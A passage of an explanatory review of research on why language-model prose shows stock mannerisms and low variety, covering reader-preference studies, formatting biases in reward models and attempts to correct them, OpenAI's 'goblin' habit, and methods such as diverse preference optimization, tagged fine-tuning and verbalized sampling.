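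This study shows what experts dislike, but not whether other readers dislike it too. In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers and models imitate celebrated authors, then showed the same passages to 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and to the 516 general readers described earlier. When judging writing quality, the trained readers chose the human passage over ordinary AI prose about 73% of the time, while the general readers chose it about 43% of the time. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with an agreement score of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

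The trained readers were less likely to choose passages that an AI detector scored as more obviously machine-written. General readers showed no such tendency. After fine-tuning removed most of the usual mannerisms, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 58% of the time. They must therefore have disliked something in the earlier prose itself, including its clichés. The trained readers had also written the human passages (though nobody judged their own), so they were not neutral, but that makes their later preference for the AI passages more striking.

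If general readers merely tolerated the style, a reward model trained on ratings from people like them would do little to discourage clichés. Ratings from trained writers would have discouraged them.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar division in earlier research. Average readers have often rated AI texts above human ones, while critics ranked stories by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. Comparisons across studies are weaker evidence because critics and average readers usually judged different texts.

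Readers can also recognise a fault and enjoy the text anyway. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each of ten winning stories in a flash fiction competition. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more, but their judgements of which stories were kitschier depended on what they meant by the word. In the main study, the 35 people who took kitsch to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative picked the AI story as kitschier in 85.1% of their judgements, compared with 31.8% for the 22 who took it to mean bad art. Someone who calls AI fiction kitsch may therefore still choose it.

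Expertise in a subject doesn't have the same effect as training in writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 researchers passages from papers in their own field, language processing, along with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The researchers rated the polished versions clearer and more exciting overall, yet their comments were negative about language models. The pilot was small, but it suggests that what people say about AI writing may not predict how they will judge a particular passage.

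### What different groups of judges reward

Public preference datasets offer another comparison, because some record the choices of recruited annotators and others the votes of people using a website. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of them in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held constant.

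| Dataset | Who judged | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| PRISM | Recruited annotators | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| HH-RLHF | Recruited annotators | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
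| Reddit | Users of the forum | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Users of the forum | A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |

Raters and readers largely agree about formatting. Structured answers beat plain paragraphs across the datasets, which is evidence against the idea that only hurried, paid raters like lists. Raters and readers disagree more about tone. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favour informality, while an informal tone hurts an answer in PRISM more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. A company that relied on annotators like PRISM's could end up with a more formal assistant than many of its users would choose.

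The two groups were judging different kinds of conversation, though. PRISM's organisers encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where few people want a joke. Reddit users were voting on other people's comments, often for entertainment. The differences may therefore come from the conversations, and the same person might have both sets of preferences. The features are also too broad to show what anyone thinks of "delve" or an em dash.

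In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. It could give more than one reason per vote, and it suggested clarity for 48% of them, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. It mentioned originality and humour more often for creative requests. Fifty people usually found these guesses plausible, but they too were guessing why somebody else had voted. If the guesses are right, most voters wanted substance, and a word like "intricate" would have helped mainly by making an answer seem more thorough.

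#### Preferences that the data can't record

A dataset can record a dislike only if the answers differ in the disliked feature. Movva and colleagues call features that vary "measurable preferences" and show that these depend on how the organisers obtained the answers. PRISM used 21 models, so its answers vary in tone and style. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers expressing different values, so the content varies but the style stays fairly constant, and annotators who disliked that style had little opportunity to vote against it.

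Chakrabarty and colleagues make a related objection in their editing study. When raters choose between two paragraphs with the same faults, the model learns nothing about avoiding them, and the usual procedure doesn't let raters reject both. So a tic that appears in nearly all the answers raters see can survive even if every rater dislikes it. This may matter more as models become more alike, because a company that compares answers from several similar models will still find few without the tic.

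#### Readers who disagree with the majority

Even a clear average preference can leave many readers dissatisfied. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was the least popular feature overall, but annotators also differed on it far more than on any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

If readers are similar, nearly one in five would prefer no lists, while the rest want them. As in the coffee example, training a single policy on the pooled choices could all but erase the minority's preference. Many people could then sincerely complain about lists even if most readers disagreed with them and the majority's taste had been judged correctly.

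### Has anyone measured whether readers dislike the style?

The claim that few readers like this style is made far more often than it is tested. Researchers have measured trained writers' dislike of it, but for ordinary readers they have mostly measured choices between whole texts, which often favour the AI. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), for example, lay readers preferred the AI article for clarity in 62% of 495 responses. Such choices show that readers found the whole article acceptable, but they may still have disliked many of its mannerisms.

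The best evidence about individual habits is narrow. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the people who rejected needless jargon and padding were three of the paper's authors. Annotators in Community Alignment mostly wanted lists. No one seems to have tested the "not X but Y" construction by having ordinary readers compare otherwise identical texts with and without it.

Repeated exposure has been studied even less. No published experiment appears to have given the same people large amounts of model prose over weeks and recorded how their ratings changed. The closest evidence, which compares people with more and less experience of AI, doesn't show that experience leads to dislike. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more tolerant, and sometimes appreciative, when they learned that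 AI had helped write a text.

Experience doesn't reliably help people recognise the style either. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations to AI ones, but frequent AI users were no better than others at telling the two apart. One participant said they would have had "no inkling" that AI had translated the book if they had found it on their own shelves. By contrast, Miletić and Falk cite a study in which frequent users of language models were better at spotting AI-written news. The translated books were originally written by humans, so the AI versions may have contained fewer of the usual signs.

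In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who were told after each guess whether they were right found the AI texts more readable about as often as those who received no feedback. Learning to recognise the style didn't make it seem harder to read, at least within a single experiment.

None of these results rules out fatigue, because readers can find a text easy to read without enjoying it. Comparing frequent users with occasional ones has a further weakness, because people who strongly dislike the prose are less likely to become frequent users.

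## The third test: what happens when the feedback is changed

If feedback gives a model its habits, changing the feedback should change them. Experiments partly support this. When researchers add a bias towards bold type or certain names to the preference data, the trained model picks it up. It is harder to test whether a habit that nobody planted can be removed the same way. Someone has to correct the feedback, train the model again and see whether the habit fades. A new commercial release can't provide that test on its own. Claude Opus 5.5 writes prose that is easier to read than its predecessor's, but this does little to identify the cause unless Anthropic also discloses what it changed in training.

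### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train the unwanted leanings out of their four reward models. They took pairs from the original preference data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. The original winner remained the preferred answer in each new pair. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

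After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, averaged over the five features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, hardly changed.

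The method explains the rise for structure. Every new pair treats the added feature as a fault. That suits jargon, which people had mostly rejected. But people had preferred lists, and the original reward models' scores already matched that preference, so training the models to score lists lower could only move them away from people's choices. A developer using this method therefore has to first find out whether readers want each feature.

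The smaller changes may be partly noise, because each feature had only 100 test pairs. For every feature except vagueness, the team recruited the judges through Prolific from the United States and Britain. The team also didn't train a chat model on the corrected reward models' scores to see whether it would write less vaguely.

Zhang and colleagues, the team behind *From Lists to Emojis*, built the correction into the reward model itself. Their model gives each answer two scores, q for quality and f for formatting, and fits raters' choices with the sum q + f. Training also minimises an extra term,

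λ ( |ρ(q, n)| − ρ(f, n) )

where n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The first part pushes the correlation between quality and formatting towards zero. The second rewards the formatting score for tracking the count, so that f absorbs whatever raters gave for formatting alone. The developer can then throw f away and train with q.

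This worked poorly for bold type, which appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. Many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. The team recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by grouping the pairs with bold type together and skipping the extra term elsewhere. The table compares the result with the cruder method of deleting every pair that contained formatting. The first two columns show how often the reward model chose the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, and the others show accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

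| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Separate scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Both remedies nearly eliminated the effect of formatting on the reward model's scores. But deletion also removed 57% of the preference data, and with it much of what the model could have learned about quality.

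A reward model that is indifferent to formatting doesn't reflect people's liking for lists, though, and it doesn't guarantee plainer answers either. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to re-rank existing chat models, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third place to first, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, but they didn't use it to train a new chat model. Their closest test was an earlier experiment in which DPO added formatting even when the reward model had learned from data with no formatted answers. The covariance formula for ideal training is consistent with this result if a model's better answers happen to be the formatted ones.

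### OpenAI's goblin repair

After tracing ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the reward for its Nerdy personality, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data containing those words. Mentions fell after the retirement, then rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality.

OpenAI attributes the drop to Nerdy's retirement, which removed the instructions that drew out the habit but didn't necessarily involve any retraining. Nerdy replies had contained two-thirds of all mentions of "goblin". If those users had simply begun to receive ordinary replies, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, which would look like a successful repair even though the model itself hadn't changed.

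The rise in GPT-5.5 is more informative because it confirms that the model no longer needed the Nerdy instructions to produce goblins. Retiring a personality therefore can't undo what training has already taught. But we can't tell from the rise which part of training was responsible, since GPT-5.5 may have been trained directly on the old reward and its SFT data also contained many goblins. Nor is the rise evidence against the repair, which came too late to affect GPT-5.5.

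A fair test needs a model that OpenAI trained entirely after the changes, and the company's April 2026 account includes no figures for such a model. Even a clear fall in creature words would leave the cause uncertain, because removing them from the training data should make them rarer wherever they came from. Testing the effect of the reward would require removing the reward while leaving the data unchanged.

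In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding agent, Codex, and published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without it, so anyone can compare the same model with and without the instruction. If the model mentions goblins again once the instruction is removed, the habit was still in the model.

### Training for variety

In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues change how training pairs are chosen so that preference training accounts for how often a model gives an answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Standard practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Their method instead picks the most unusual answer above a quality threshold as the winner and the least unusual answer below a threshold as the loser, then trains on the pair with DPO as usual.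 They aim to make all high-scoring answers about equally likely.

Suppose a model writes eight stories, five of them about lighthouses. The best lighthouse story scores 9 and a story about a night bus scores 8. The standard method rewards the lighthouse story, while the new method, with a threshold of 7, rewards the bus story. The model's training then reflects that it writes about lighthouses too often, which no rater comparing two stories could see. The rewarded story scores one point lower, and the threshold determines how much quality the developer is willing to give up.

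The method still favors whatever the reward model scores highly, because an answer must score well before its originality counts. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which reimplements the method as a comparison, used a reward model called ArmoRM to score answers, then took winners from the top quarter and losers from the bottom quarter. Zhang and colleagues had found that ArmoRM gave the higher score to the version with bold type in 98% of otherwise identical pairs. A model trained this way could learn to write about many subjects and put bold type in all of them. Other tics can also survive a change of subject, such as naming a character Elias.

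#### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, worked on SFT and used no preference training at all. They start from the idea that example answers teach a model how to write a good answer and also, as a side effect, what to write about. If z stands for the subject matter of an answer, the two parts are

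P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where R is the probability of choosing subject z for prompt x, Q is the probability of writing answer y on that subject, and the sum runs over subjects. The team wanted to learn Q from the examples and keep R from the base model.

The researchers had a language model label each chunk of the pretraining documents with short tags for its topic, location, characters and so on. They then trained a new model to predict the tags along with the text. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also came with tags, but the model was not trained to predict them, so it learned almost nothing from the examples about which tags to choose. When asked for a story, the finished model first writes its own tags and then a story to fit them.

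The team measured variety as the average entropy of eight attributes, including the story's location, genre and main character's name. The last column below shows the share of the variety loss from ordinary SFT that the tags prevented.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
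| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues emphasise the 85%, which is the best of the three results. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size, and a language model judged the stories to be as good even when they were much more varied. The printed samples are less reassuring. The ordinary model begins with a girl named Alice whose heart is as vast as the ocean. The tagged model describes a rise in crime and a decline in medicine, then adds, "Something similar happened to the geographical context". Its story is less familiar but barely makes sense. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, so a larger one might handle unusual subjects better.

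A further experiment changed only the variety of the examples. The team fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The tags made this effect much weaker. This is more direct evidence for imitation than a comparison of public checkpoints, because the researchers controlled the examples.

They also found that ordinary SFT on more examples made models' output less varied. Skobelev and colleagues instead trained models on people's survey answers and solutions to programming problems, and found that more examples brought variety closer to the human level. Before fine-tuning, some models' programming solutions were less varied than people's, and others' were more varied. Fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

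Their explanation is a theorem. Let C be the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, p the distribution of people's answers and q the model's. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL( p ‖ q )

If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that imitates its examples closely must therefore repeat itself about as often as the examples do. It will repeat itself less if the examples come from a varied group of people than if they come from a chat model that keeps telling the same story.

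*PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, also aims for variety, but in training on verifiable rewards. When a model's attempts at a problem are all versions of one solution, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reinforce. The method lets the model sample different correct solutions, and its developers report that this kept mathematics and code answers more varied during training. They were trying to improve exploration, so the result doesn't address prose.

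### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also get more variety from a finished model. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory of typicality bias, recommend verbalized sampling, which works as follows:

1. The user asks for five answers to a request, each with a probability beside it.
2. The instructions tell the model to sample at random from the full range of answers, or only from those with a probability below 0.10 if the user wants something more unusual.
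3. The model writes all five in one reply.
4. The user chooses among them, or repeats the request to collect more.

The team reasons that training narrows the reply to each kind of request separately. A request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, while a request for five gets a typical list, which has to contain five different jokes. Also asking for each joke's probability should draw out something closer to the spread of jokes the base model learned. To illustrate this, they asked for the name of a US state. Direct requests kept returning California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a collection of web text.

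In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, and the team found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

These comparisons with direct requests test two changes at once, asking for several answers and asking for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also beat plain lists, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that it did not. They measured coverage, the total quality score of all distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows coverage after 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions.

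| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer you can think of | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Wording from verbalized sampling, without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities slightly improved results with the original wording, but the plain request for a list did best with both models. This doesn't quite reproduce the earlier experiments, because Liu and colleagues asked for all possible answers instead of five and didn't test the version that asks only for improbable ones. Their measure also counts quality, as scored by a reward model trained on the Skywork data, whose biases Bharadwaj and colleagues had documented. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write several answers together.

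Long lists contain more distinct answers, but their average quality is lower. With a model picked at random for each question, 50 answers requested one at a time included about 14 distinct ones and averaged 4.9 out of 10 for quality. When the models listed as many answers as they could, about 28 were distinct, but average quality fell to 3.7. The listed answers were also shorter, and they got worse later in the list. A single request may be better for someone who needs one good story, unlike someone who is looking for ideas and can discard most of a list.

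Another option is to use several models. No model gave the most varied answers to every question, so Liu and colleagues trained a small program to choose a model for each one. This raised coverage from 23.8% with the best single model to 26.3%. Choosing the best model every time would have given 33.0%.

### Suppressing "not X but Y"

Asking for five answers does little to remove a tic that appears in all five. Boggia tried several ways of removing the "not X but Y" family of constructions from Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts. The table shows how often they appeared per 10,000 words; human writers used them about 14 times in speeches and 12 in essays.

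| Attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on the plain answers from 797 pairs | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Six drafts, keeping the one with the fewest corrections | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| A second pass to rewrite the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |

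DPO failed even though the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly. This could happen because DPO's loss depends only on how much more the plain answer's probability has grown than the emphatic one's. Training can therefore lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the emphatic one's probability falls more, and the lost probability can then move to other answers that are just as emphatic. The increase may be noise, since the starting rate differed by 15 points between the two training experiments. At most, the result shows that this small attempt at DPO didn't work, and preference training may still have helped create the habit.

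SFT reduced corrections too much, to far below the human rate. Boggia had trained the model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose strength can be adjusted. At three-quarters strength, essays contained 12.3 corrections per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human rate. But the same setting removed them entirely from speeches, and at one-quarter strength promotional texts had more than with the adapter off (96.0 against 68.5). A single setting therefore can't produce a natural rate in every genre.

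The instruction worked best with the larger Claude models, which stopped using the figure, while the smallest roughly halved its use. The reductions were statistically significant for speeches and essays but not for promotional texts. The instruction also named the patterns that the counting software looks for, and in tests that software found only about half of the corrections that human annotators had marked, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models using the same figure in different words. Boggia looked over the adapter's texts informally but didn't measure whether any of the remedies changed the meaning.

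### What a successful prompt can't reveal

A model that writes five different stories in one reply can still produce variety, even if it often writes about a lighthouse when asked for a single story. Similarly, a model that drops "not X but Y" on request can still write without it. Neither result shows what made the model's usual answer more likely.

Preference training could have caused this repetition, because raters who compare single jokes influence the reply to "tell me a joke" much more than the reply to "tell me five". Imitation would have a similar effect if the SFT examples contained the same few jokes whenever a user asked for one. Even a model that neither stage had distorted would repeat itself if one joke was much more probable than the others, because it starts each conversation afresh. Similarly, a person asked to name a vegetable on five separate days may say "carrot" every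 time, but will name five different vegetables if asked for five at once.

Prompts restore only some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues used them to recover about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Springer and colleagues tested public Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that asking for several stories in one conversation helped but left a gap. Some of the loss therefore affects lists as well as single answers, though we can't tell from its size when it happened.

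Comparing single-answer and list prompts at each checkpoint is more useful. If preference training hides the variety, single answers should become more alike during DPO while lists from the same checkpoints stay varied. If the difference between single answers and lists is already as large after SFT as after DPO, the example answers are the more likely cause. If the base model also shows this difference, part of what looks like damage from training comes from asking for one answer at a time.
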